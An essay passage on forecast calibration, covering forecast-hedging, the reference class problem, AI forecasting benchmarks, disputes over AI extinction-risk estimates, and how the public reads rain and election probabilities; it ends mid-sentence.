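Dawid's theorem concerns what forecasters must believe about their own calibration. Whether they will in fact be calibrated depends on what happens, and Oakes (1985) replied that, for any fixed way of turning past data into forecasts, some pattern of events would make the forecasts miscalibrated. For example, if it rained exactly when the forecast was below 50%, it would rain on every day with a forecast of 30% and on no day with a forecast of 70%.

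Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that forecasters can avoid this problem by choosing their forecasts partly at random. An imaginary opponent who controls the weather may know the method and the odds of each forecast, but must choose the weather without knowing which forecast will be drawn. The forecaster can then be calibrated in the long run whatever the opponent does.

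Foster and Hart later found simpler methods, based on what they call forecast-hedging. Suppose a forecaster uses only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and records for each figure how many more rainy days there have been than the forecasts implied. It has rained on 5 of the 10 days with a 30% forecast, which is 2 more than expected, and on 3 of the 10 days with a 40% forecast, which is 1 fewer than expected. The forecaster then says 30% with probability 1/3 and 40% with probability 2/3, which balances the two errors because 2 × 1/3 = 1 × 2/3.

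If it rains, the excess at 30% grows by 0.7 if the forecaster said 30%, and the shortfall at 40% shrinks by 0.6 if the forecaster said 40%. If it stays dry, the excess shrinks by 0.3 or the shortfall grows by 0.4. After weighting each change by the size of the existing error and the chance of that forecast, the average harm exceeds the average repair by the same small amount in both cases:

2/3 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 2/3 × (0.4 − 0.3) ≈ 0.07.

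The record therefore stays close to calibrated whatever the weather. The remaining error comes from the ten-point gap between the two figures, so a finer scale reduces it. The forecaster can always find either a figure with no error or a neighbouring pair like this one, because it can't rain on fewer than 0% of days or on more than 100%.

The method uses no data on clouds or air pressure. Foster and Hart say that "backcasting" would be a better name, since it only corrects the past record. They suggest that the good calibration of many well-known forecasters might be less mysterious because the method is so easy, though they don't claim that those forecasters consciously use it. Höltgen adds that such methods often settle on the base rate, which would make the forecaster like A.

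### What calibration is good for

Researchers disagree about how useful calibration is, since forecasters can be calibrated without knowing anything about their subject. Perdomo and Recht think its main use is communication. When a calibrated forecaster says 30%, listeners know that such events have happened about 30% of the time. They write that "beyond this property of shared interpretation, calibration doesn't mean much". They give the example of a random string of zeros and ones, half of each. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone guess the next digit.

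A shared interpretation of forecasts can still be worth a lot of money. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer that used an old, uncalibrated sales forecast for years. Its buyers had learned to order more stock than the forecast suggested. When the company switched to a more accurate and calibrated forecast, it lost money until the buyers stopped making that adjustment. Foster and Hart also imagine a traveller arriving in an unfamiliar city and deciding whether to unpack an umbrella. If forecasters everywhere are calibrated, the traveller can follow the same rule in every city without studying the local forecaster's habits.

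Höltgen argues that calibration does more than this, because it lets people foresee how much they will gain or lose in total. Suppose a stallholder works on 50 Saturdays and 200 weekdays a year, and rain costs $200 on a Saturday and $50 on a weekday. The year's loss is

$200 × (rainy Saturdays) + $50 × (rainy weekdays).

If the forecasts are calibrated on both Saturdays and weekdays, and they add up to 15 for Saturdays and 60 for weekdays, then it will rain on 15 Saturdays and 60 weekdays. The stallholder will lose $6,000, exactly the expected loss calculated from the forecasts. Höltgen's general proof also replaces the number of events in each group with the sum of the forecast probabilities for that group.

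The forecasts also have to be calibrated on the right groups of days. If it rains on 25 Saturdays and 50 weekdays, the forecasts are still right about the total of 75 rainy days, but the stallholder loses $7,500. Ordinary calibration, at each stated probability, is enough for people whose costs are the same every day and who act whenever the forecast passes some threshold, but it isn't enough for the stallholder.

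The three rain forecasters help show how far the two sides disagree. For the earlier walker, getting wet is three times as bad as carrying an umbrella needlessly, so the threshold is 25%. With A's forecasts, the walker carries the umbrella every day, at an average loss of 0.7 units. With B's, the walker carries it only on cloudy days, and the average loss falls to 0.4. The walker can foresee both losses because A and B are calibrated. C has the same discrimination as B, but all of C's forecasts are above 25%, so a walker who takes them at face value carries the umbrella every day and again loses 0.7 on average.

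Perdomo and Recht are right that calibration adds no knowledge of the weather, since anyone with C's record can recover B's forecasts. But the walker without that record loses 0.3 units a day, so Höltgen is right that miscalibration is harmful.

Foster and Hart prove a related result in *Proper Calibeating*. If forecasts are calibrated, someone who always takes the best action according to them will not find, looking back over a long record, that switching to another action on all the days with a given forecast would have been better overall. This holds whatever losses the person faces from each action and outcome, provided the losses are bounded and stay the same from day to day. The walker who trusts C, by contrast, would have done better to leave the umbrella at home whenever C forecast 30%.

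Gopalan and Hu describe calibration in another way, as the inability to tell two worlds apart. In the real world, the weather determines whether it rains. In the forecaster's world, a computer determines this by tossing a biased coin each day, which lands on rain with exactly the probability the forecaster stated. Suppose an observer sees only pairs of forecasts and outcomes, such as "30%, dry" and "50%, rain". Gopalan and Hu show that the forecaster is perfectly calibrated if and only if each pair occurs as often in one world as in the other, so that the observer can't tell which world the pairs come from.

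This also explains how A can be calibrated and still know so little. An observer who sees the morning sky will soon distinguish A's world from the real one, because it rains on 30% of clear days in A's world and on 10% in the real world. Gopalan and Hu recommend a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within many subgroups as well as overall. Their example is a model that predicts disease accurately for patients in general but not for the few with a certain medical history, who would have good reason to distrust it.

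### Records of people and AI systems

Weather forecasters have long had a reputation for good calibration. Dawid cites a 1977 study by Murphy and Robert Winkler, who found that experienced forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated. Höltgen quotes a 1963 study which found that even beginners were well calibrated, except at very high or low probabilities. Weather forecasters also get the feedback that Dawid's theorem requires, since they see the result the next day.

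The best-known forecasters of politics and economics are the "superforecasters", the top performers in Tetlock's tournaments. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that their expected calibration error is about 0.03 to 0.05. The table of 200 invented forecasts had an error of 0.045, which luck alone could produce, so an error that small is hard to tell from perfect calibration unless the record is long.

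The same study tested AI language models on 300 questions from Kalshi, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, made by Anthropic, had a Brier score of 0.227, which is better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%. The study reports scores of 0.15 to 0.20 for superforecasters on similar questions, and concludes that the models are particularly weak at judging their own uncertainty. But the human scores come from other questions, where the base-rate variance may have been different.

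Calibration also varied by subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 were well calibrated on politics and geopolitics, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 had larger errors on entertainment and technology.

Such errors can be corrected afterwards, as they were for forecaster C. The usual method, Platt scaling, adjusts a forecast's odds in the same way as Le adjusted market prices. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research by Metaculus, reports that Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of AI forecasters in its tournaments by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The correction can't change discrimination, so the whole gain came from better calibration. A gain of 0.016 suggests that the original forecasts were typically off by at least 13 points, its square root. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes another system that also uses statistical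 correction.

Some of the strongest claims for AI forecasters rest on few questions or on questions that were already resolved. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) mentions a study in which a group of 12 models rivalled a human crowd on 31 questions, too few to reveal much about calibration. The Metaculus review describes another study, in which an AI system scored 0.0934 on 177 questions and a human crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). Before correction, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, and the researchers did not correct the crowd's forecasts in the same way. Resolved questions are also a problem because a model may have seen the answers in training or may find them in a search.

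Live tests avoid this by asking forecasters questions before anyone knows the results. In four quarterly comparisons on Metaculus, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems each time. AI systems have improved since. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own live test. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

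The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, objects that this compares improving AI systems with a "frozen human baseline". The institute had acknowledged the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Its ranking measures overall accuracy, which combines calibration and discrimination, so two systems with the same rank may need different remedies. A system that discriminates well but is poorly calibrated needs only a correction like C's, while a calibrated system that can't tell likely events from unlikely ones needs better information or judgement.

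## What calibration says about a single event

Suppose it is cloudy this morning in the city that forecasters A and B cover. Forecaster A, who gives the same figure every day, says there is a 30% chance of rain. Forecaster B, who says 10% on clear mornings and 50% on cloudy ones, says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet their forecasts for the same day differ by 20 percentage points. Whether or not it rains, the result won't show which of them was right.

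In a place where it rains on 30% of all days and 50% of cloudy days, two forecasters give the chance of rain on a cloudy day. Forecaster A, who hasn't looked at the sky, says 30%, and forecaster B, who has, says 50%. Both figures are correct frequencies for groups of days that include today. Someone who hears both forecasts should use B's, because B knows everything A knows and also knows that today is cloudy.

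The choice is harder when forecasters know different things. Suppose another forecaster never looks at the sky but reads a barometer, and also says 50% today. Each of the two clues has raised the odds of rain from 3:7 to 1:1, which means multiplying them by 7/3. If the clues are independent, in the sense that on rainy days and on dry days alike the clouds give no hint of the barometer reading, both multiplications apply:

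3/7 × 7/3 × 7/3 = 7/3, or a probability of 70%.

A listener who hears "50%" from both forecasters should therefore say 70%. More generally, Dawid notes that a person who combines several experts' probabilities will usually get a different figure, even if the experts all agree.

### Angelina Jolie's 87%

In May 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in The New York Times about her decision to have both breasts removed as a precaution. She carried a faulty BRCA1 gene, and her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. According to Dawid, the figure seems to come from the website of the company Myriad Genetics, which said that people with a mutation in BRCA1 or a second gene, BRCA2, had risks of "up to 87%" by the age of 70. The figure is therefore the top of a range of frequencies in a group. Dawid asks whether Jolie or her doctors were right to treat it as her own risk.

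Jolie belonged to many groups, and the frequency of breast cancer would differ between them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 87 of every 100 carriers develop breast cancer by 70, and that 20 of them do so before 40. Among carriers who reach 40 without it, 67 of 80 will develop it by 70, or about 84%. Counting only carriers of BRCA1, or only those with a similar family history, would change the figure again. Each extra detail makes the group more like Jolie but also smaller, until she is its only member and there is no frequency to look up.

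Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of similar cases used to calculate a frequency. People usually raise the problem as an objection to defining probability as frequency, but Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations also have versions of it, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief.

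The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest group for which there are reliable data. This rule favours B over A, since cloudy days are a subset of all days, but it doesn't help when neither group contains the other. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we count him as a spectator, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. Reichenbach's rule excludes the 99% but doesn't settle which of the other two to use.

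These particular numbers happen to be enough to answer the question. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which would make 11 people if the groups didn't overlap, but only 10 people paid. Someone must therefore be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred, so he paid. If 20 spectators had paid, we couldn't tell whether he was one of them.

### Whether one event has a probability

A strict frequentist holds that Jolie had no probability of getting cancer, just as a country has a birth rate but a single mother doesn't. The advantage of this view is that anyone can check a frequency by counting. Dawid says people generally accept applying a group's frequency to one member if all the members are alike in every relevant way. That condition is plausible for coin tosses but not for patients.

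But Jolie had to decide about her own body. Appleby argues that every probability applies to a single case when somebody uses it. A patient deciding whether to have an operation may know how often it causes brain damage, but is betting on one operation either way.

Appleby finds the same reasoning in the frequentists' own examples. Frequentists decline to predict one toss of a fair coin, but they are nearly certain that 10,000 tosses will produce between 48% and 52% heads. The chance of a result outside that range is about 1 in 16,000 (Appleby's figure of one in a million is too low). Those 10,000 tosses are a single run, so anyone who treats that chance as negligible is applying a probability to one event. Defining probability as the frequency in an infinite series of tosses creates a worse problem. If a coin landed heads half the time for longer than the Earth will exist, and a quarter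 of the time forever after, its probability of heads would be 25% by that definition, which wouldn't help anyone predict a toss today.

Appleby's view is weakest in explaining where the probability for a single case comes from. Suppose a machine displays a random 20-digit number when someone presses a button, but machines from a faulty batch only produce numbers that begin with ten zeros. A buyer presses the button once and sees a number that begins with ten zeros. A faulty machine is ten billion times as likely as a sound one to display that number. If 1 machine in 1,000 is faulty, the odds are about ten million to one that the buyer has a faulty one. If only 1 in 10²⁰ is faulty, the odds are ten billion to one that the machine is fine. A buyer who doesn't know the proportion of faulty machines has to guess it. Appleby admits this, and replies that frequentist methods depend on similar guesses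 but don't make them explicit. The guess can also be very rough, since the buyer's machine is probably faulty if the proportion is anywhere well above one in ten billion.

A subjectivist accepts such guesses openly. On this view, the 87% was the credence of Jolie or her doctors, and a person can have a credence in a single event. A theorem of de Finetti explains why group frequencies still matter. Suppose someone has no information that distinguishes the members of a group, so that shuffling the members would not change the probability they give to any pattern of results. De Finetti proved that this person must expect the frequency in a long series to settle at some value, and that on learning the value they must adopt it as their credence for each member.

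The condition fails as soon as the person knows something about one member, and the reference class problem then returns. In an example of Dawid's, Karl is about to sit a statistics exam. Suppose students fail 20% of exams overall, Karl fails 10% of his, and 40% of students fail statistics. Both 10% and 40% are defensible figures for Karl, but each ignores half the evidence. One way to combine them is to compare odds. Karl's odds of failing are 4/9 of the average student's, and the odds of failing statistics are 8/3 of those for the average exam, so

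1/4 × 4/9 × 8/3 = 0.30, or a probability of about 23%.

This assumes that Karl's advantage is the same in every subject, which the three percentages can't show. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), an article about medicine, raises the same objection to calling probabilities credences to avoid the reference class problem, because doctors still have to know which facts should constrain the credence.

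### Testing individual forecasts on groups

Dawid concludes that no way of deriving an individual's risk from group frequencies is fully satisfactory, and tries the reverse. A forecaster first gives each individual a probability, by any method, and others then test those probabilities on groups.

Ordinary calibration is too easy a test. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always says 50% passes it, but fails if the tester looks only at every second day, because it rains on all of those days or on none. In Dawid's strictest test, the tester can check any group of days picked out using information the forecaster also had, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. He proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every such test, their forecasts must get closer and closer together as the series goes on. Group frequencies therefore nearly determine the individual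 probabilities, and nobody has to choose a reference class.

This result concerns an endless series, so a forecaster could change any particular forecast, including Jolie's, and still pass. No method can guarantee a pass. Different probabilities can also be right for people with different information. If A has no window, A's 30% passes every test based on A's information, and B's 50% passes every test based on information that includes the sky. Dawid adds that people who have the better information should use it.

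Dawid advises that an expert who must judge for a parole board whether a prisoner will commit a violent act should consider everything known about him and others, and name the odds at which they would bet. The board can trust the figure to a limited extent if the expert's other forecasts have passed suitable tests. It shouldn't ask how close the figure is to the prisoner's true risk, because Dawid thinks there is no such thing.

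Höltgen goes further and argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method. The method reduces a situation to a few features, such as "woman with this mutation", and then turns them into a number, perhaps by looking it up in a table. Even the usual roulette probabilities come from such a method, which ignores everything except the symmetry of the wheel. In the 1960s the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than those probabilities do.

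On this account Jolie was right to call 87% her risk, provided she understood that another sound method could have given a different figure. Höltgen thinks the reference class problem isn't really a problem, since people can choose the method they expect to be calibrated on the events they care about. A doctor who advises hundreds of carriers can choose this way, because errors in both directions will roughly cancel. But Jolie faced only a few decisions this serious, and Höltgen concedes that nobody can count on calibration over so few. He says a method's good record still gives her some reason to rely on its figure, and suggests that people in her position may reasonably be more cautious than the average outcome would justify.

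### When two models disagree about many people

To tell which of two models is better, we need outcomes from many patients on whom they disagree, not just one. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) proves that people who accept the same data can't keep using two models that differ widely about many individuals.

Forecaster C says 30% on clear mornings and 70% on cloudy ones. C has the same Brier score as forecaster A, 0.21, so their scores give no reason to prefer either.

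1. Collect the cases where the two forecasts differ by more than a chosen margin, and separate those where the first forecaster's figure is higher from those where the second's is. Here there is only one group, the cloudy mornings, when C's figure is higher.
2. Count how often the event happened in that group. It rained on 50% of cloudy mornings.
3. Compare this with each forecaster's average for the group. A's 30% is 20 points too low and C's 70% is 20 points too high.
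4. Shift the mistaken forecasts by the size of the error. Both forecasters now say 50% on cloudy mornings.
5. Repeat until the forecasts rarely differ by more than the margin.

In step 3, at least one forecaster must be wrong, because one frequency can't equal two different averages. Each correction lowers a Brier score by the group's share of all cases times the square of the error. In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, so both scores improve from 0.21 to 0.19.

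The process also has to end. Suppose two models differ by more than ε about a share α of people. The larger of the two groups in step 1 contains at least α/2 of all people, and one of the models is wrong about its average by at least ε/2. Correcting that model therefore improves its score by at least

α/2 × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

When two models disagree by 20 percentage points about 20% of people, each correction lowers their combined score by at least 0.001. If both models start with scores of 0.21, their combined score can fall by at most 0.42, so they need at most 420 corrections, and usually far fewer.

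Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure leads to agreement, not necessarily to the truth. A and C both still say 30% on clear mornings, when it rains only 10% of the time, and the procedure doesn't check those mornings because A and C agree on them. It would check them if B joined. Recalibration alone can't turn A's forecasts into B's, but comparing A with B can, because their disagreements show which mornings A needs to treat differently.

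A few disagreements may also remain. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom two models still differ after the corrections. They can't say what his probability is. They suggest that such cases are rare enough for an institution to refer them to a panel of experts or to use whichever forecast is better for the person. Roth and Tolbert conclude that the reference class problem shrinks when people make many predictions but remains unsolved for a single one.

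### Events without precedent

All these tests need a large number of similar events. Some people forecast events that have never happened, such as the extinction of humanity because of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on such forecasts. Their argument has six steps:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom must give reasons that don't depend on controversial beliefs which reasonable people can reject. A probability by itself isn't a reason.
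2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar past cases, by calculating from a theory, or by pointing to a good record of judgement.
3. There are no past cases similar enough to extinction caused by AI.
4. There is no theory from which to calculate its probability.
5. Nobody has a record that shows skill at estimating it.
6. So these probabilities can't justify policy, especially costly policy such as restricting AI development.

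Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the similarity between past cases and a new one is a matter of degree. Insurers' estimates of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which past data they use, which is good enough for insurance. Political events are harder to forecast this way. In 2015, forecasters could compare a Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations, countries leaving treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, researchers have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

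On theory, they contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers can estimate how often large impacts should happen from the thousands of small ones they have seen, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. An asteroid is a purely physical system, whereas the risk from AI depends on future inventions and on what governments do about them.

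Forecasters then have to rely on judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade each other.

| Group | Lowest quarter at or below | Median | Highest quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

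Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. They also suspect that the estimates are too high. They argue that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that anyone who believes this can reasonably think it might change the world for the worse. People who already think extinction is likely may also be more inclined to take up forecasting.

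They don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, and they welcome forecasts of AI's performance on tests or its economic effects.

One of their complaints about inflated numbers is mistaken, though. They note that a forecaster who is unsure of the risk scores best by reporting the mean of the possible values, although the median may be closer to what we think of as the forecaster's belief. Suppose someone considers three accounts of AI equally plausible, and the chance of extinction is 10% under one, 0.1% under another and 0.001% under the third. The median is 0.1%, but the forecaster's actual credence is the mean, 3.4%, so reporting it exaggerates nothing. It averages over the three cases, just as the 70% forecast for the bill averaged over the case with an election and the case without one.

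### Checking a forecast of 1%

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of human extinction at 1% and another at one in a million. People can compare the forecasts afterwards only if humanity survives. The second forecaster gave survival a probability about 1.01 times as high as the first did (0.999999 / 0.99), so survival would only barely favour the second forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's record on other questions can show, in practice, whether their small probabilities are usually too large. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The first always reports the true probability, and the second does the same but never reports less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better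 logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks.

That conclusion is too strong, because the calculation treats the two scores as independent, as if the forecasters had answered different questions. If both answer the same questions, they get identical scores on the 99% where they agree, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the difference between their scores. The number of forecasts needed then falls to roughly 100,000 on either score. Only about 1,000 of these concern events with a probability below 1%, and a tester could ask only about such events.

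Checking calibration directly takes even fewer forecasts. The table shows the probability that none of a set of independent events happens if each has the 1% chance a forecaster gave it.

| Number of events | If 1% is right | If the true chance is 0.1% | If it is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99.99% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 99.97% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 99.9% |

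If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 events and none happens, the forecasts are still quite believable. If none of 300 happens, they are in doubt. Showing that a forecaster habitually exaggerates small risks therefore takes hundreds of unrelated events, and few forecasters have given 1% to that many. Three hundred forecasts about the same war would not be enough, because one ceasefire could settle them all.

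The harder problem is whether skill on those questions carries over to extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the case to a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. The record shouldn't make anyone expect aliens. But its weight depends on how likely the skill is to transfer. Suppose that without any record you would give a 50% chance that a forecaster's small numbers about AI are reliable, and that a good record makes you 95% sure of their small numbers on ordinary questions. If there is a 10% chance that skill on the ordinary questions carries over to AI, and the record is otherwise irrelevant, your confidence about AI should be

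0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 50% = 54.5%.

If the chance of transfer is 50%, it rises to 72.5%. For extinction the lower figure seems closer to right, so a good record should count for a little. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give a good record some weight. They write that anyone who does rely on the tournament's estimates should use the superforecasters', because trained forecasters have done better than subject experts in past research.

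Another way to score forecasts of distant events is to reward people for predicting each other's forecasts. Studies found that this worked as well as ordinary scoring on some questions, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor object that, because participants have little evidence about AI, they may stay near the medians published by earlier tournaments.

### Acting without a number

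Appleby's patient makes a bet whether she has the operation or declines it, and a similar argument applies to governments. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent a disaster that would cost 1,000. Taking the precaution is cheaper on average if the chance of the disaster is above 0.1%. A government that weighs only these costs and declines the precaution is acting as if the chance were at most 0.1%, even if no official writes down a number.

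This reply is correct about the costs, but it doesn't answer the demand for justification. Officials might privately think the chance is 1% and still decline to restrict people's freedom because they can't defend the 1% in public. In that case, we couldn't infer their credence from their refusal. At most, the choice shows whether they think the chance is above or below a threshold, which depends on how well the precaution works. If it only halves the risk, the threshold doubles to 0.2%. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes a related point with asteroids. If people are sure to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid is close to zero, but that is no reason to stop looking for them. A government therefore needs two probabilities, one with the policy and one without it.

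Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates of extinction risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible. But they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk. Another commenter asks how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether their policies would be good enough if the risk were high.

The spread of estimates matters more at some thresholds for action than at others. If a precaution is worth taking when the probability is above 0.1%, the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament and at least three quarters of the AI experts would favour it. If the threshold were 2%, the median AI expert would still favour it, but at least three quarters of the superforecasters would oppose it.

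## How people read percentages: rain and elections

To understand a percentage, people need to know what it is a percentage of. Someone who hears "a 30% chance of rain" may think it will rain for 30% of the day, and someone told that a candidate has an 87% chance of winning may expect a landslide. Researchers have found both mistakes in surveys and experiments, but they disagree about how common the mistakes are and how much harm they do.

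### The event behind a rain forecast

The US National Weather Service has included probabilities in its rain forecasts since 1965. Its *Product Guide* defines rain, for this purpose, as at least 0.01 inches at any given point in the forecast area during a stated period. Snow counts as the amount of water it would make if it melted.

Forecasters get the figure by multiplying two others, according to the National Weather Service's *Precipitation Probability*. One is how sure they are that rain will form in the area or move into it. The other is the share of the area they expect the rain to cover. If a forecaster is 60% sure that showers will form over a county and expects them to cover half of it, the chance of rain at any one house is

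0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

Very different weather can produce the same forecast. The table assumes that no part of the county is more likely to get wet than another.

| What the forecaster expects | Chance at any one point | Chance somewhere in the county | Share of the county that gets wet if it rains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showers, 60% likely, over half the county | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| Widespread rain, 30% likely | 30% | 30% | 100% |
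| Showers, certain, over 30% of the county | 30% | 100% | 30% |

"It will rain in 30% of the county" is a correct prediction only in the last row. A family planning a picnic in one park needs only the 30% figure. Someone organising events across the county needs the chance that it rains somewhere in the county, which the forecast doesn't include.

The chance of rain also depends on the period the forecast covers. If the chance is 30% in the morning and 30% in the afternoon, the chance for the whole day is between 30% and 60%. It is 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) if rain in the morning and rain in the afternoon are independent.

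According to the American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Probability of precipitation (POP)*, forecasters who use another definition, such as at least a centimetre of rain, should specify the event clearly. Weather agencies calculate the probability in different ways and don't always publish their methods.

### One forecast in five cities

*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey of 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens in autumn 2002. They were asked what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means and offered three answers: it will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region, it will rain tomorrow for 30% of the time, or it will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow. The researchers counted the third answer as correct, and it is the only one under which tomorrow could be dry.

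About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the answer about days, compared with between a fifth and a third of people in the European cities. The most common answer in all four European cities was that it would rain for 30% of the time. Many Europeans picked the answer about days as the worst of the three, and one person in Milan called it "most absurd".

When people answered in their own words, they gave a wider range of explanations. Several thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black. A young woman in Athens came close to the researchers' answer: "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." Many just repeated the probability in another form.

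Hearing such forecasts for years does not seem to teach people much. The media had reported rain probabilities in New York since 1965, in Amsterdam since 1975 and in Berlin since the late 1980s, but not in Milan or Athens. Yet only New Yorkers did clearly better than the rest. People who had lived with these forecasts for more of their lives chose the right answer more often, but the correlation was only 0.2, so exposure explained about 4% of the variation. Public explanations were sometimes confusing. The Dutch weather institute's website described chances of 30–70% both as "possible" and as rain "in some places".

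Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 55.9% among those who chose the answer about days, 53.5% for time and 50.6% for region. The misreading made little difference to this decision because if it rains for 30% of the day at unpredictable times, someone who steps outside at a random moment has a 30% chance of stepping into rain. The mistake matters more to someone who needs a whole dry day. *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018) gives the example of a farmer who takes a 20% forecast to mean that it will certainly rain, postpones the harvest and loses part of the crop.

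These thresholds are also surprisingly high. By the umbrella formula, a threshold of 55.9% makes sense only for someone who minds carrying an unneeded umbrella about 1.3 times as much as getting wet. Some people may instead have treated 50% as the line between a dry forecast and a wet one.

### How the answers on offer change the result

Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues had earlier asked 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students, a similar question for *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (1980). The correct answer, a 30% chance of rain at any one point, was chosen by 39%, while 56% chose a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the area. Only 3% chose the answer about time, and another 3% chose the answer that 30% of the area would get wet if it rained.

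Murphy and colleagues tested whether people misunderstood the probability itself or the event it referred to. Most understood the probability. For an 80% forecast, 90% chose the right meaning. For a 20% forecast, 65% correctly chose odds of 8 to 2 against rain, and another 21% said it would rain on exactly 2 of 10 such occasions. That is a small mistake, since 2 is the most likely number of wet days, but the chance of exactly 2 is only 30%. Replacing the number with the words "precipitation is likely" didn't help people identify the event. Only 28% then chose the answer about a single point, compared with 39% when the forecast used a number, though that difference was small enough to be chance.

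In Eugene, 97% of people chose an answer that meant it might stay dry, while most people in the four European cities chose one that meant it would certainly rain. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that students may differ from the general public, and that the popular answers in Eugene were longer and more carefully worded.

The answer choices in the 2002 survey also left out some sensible readings, including the forecast as a fair bet. In 1971 Murphy and Robert Winkler had described a 30% forecast as the forecaster's fair price for a bet on one particular day, not as a statement about a group of similar days. Gigerenzer and colleagues reply that meteorologists judge a forecaster's accuracy over many days. That is a good reason to explain the forecast as a frequency, but it doesn't make the fair-bet reading a misunderstanding.

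*Not as gloomy as we thought* tests whether the phrase "days like tomorrow" puts people off. Computers produce forecasts by running many simulations of tomorrow's weather with slightly different starting conditions, so the researchers wrote a replacement saying that rain would fall "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts". Then 92 Americans rated five explanations of a 30% forecast, including both versions. They found the replacement easier to understand and imagine than the "days like tomorrow" version, which 34% called absolutely incomprehensible. In the final study, 67% of the people who chose one of the listed answers chose the replacement, compared with 53% who had chosen the "days like tomorrow" version in earlier research.

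Some of that gain may come from people misreading the new sentence in a different way. In a pilot study for the same paper, 29% of people thought it referred to a number of forecasters, and the list of answers in the final study didn't include that as a separate option. The 114 people in the final study also answered a more informative question, about what was uncertain in the forecast. Of these, 73% said that it might not rain at all, while about 25% thought that rain was certain and only its place or duration was in doubt.

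Other surveys give widely varying figures. Psychologists at the University of Washington, in *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), estimated that about half the population understands a 20% forecast. In a US survey by Rebecca Morss and colleagues, 29% chose the answer about days in one question and 19% in another, but only 7% in both. YouGov (2023) asked Americans what "Precipitation: 80%" means, and 63% chose an 80% probability of rain in their area, while 15% chose rain over 80% of the area. Although the correct answer nearly repeated the forecast, only 41% of adults under 30 chose it, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over.

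### From vote share to chance of winning

Election forecasts add a difficulty, because two percentages describe the same race. A candidate might expect 52% of the vote and have a 75% chance of winning. To get from one to the other, a forecaster needs to know how far the vote share forecast is likely to be off. Suppose there are two candidates and the errors follow a bell curve. Then

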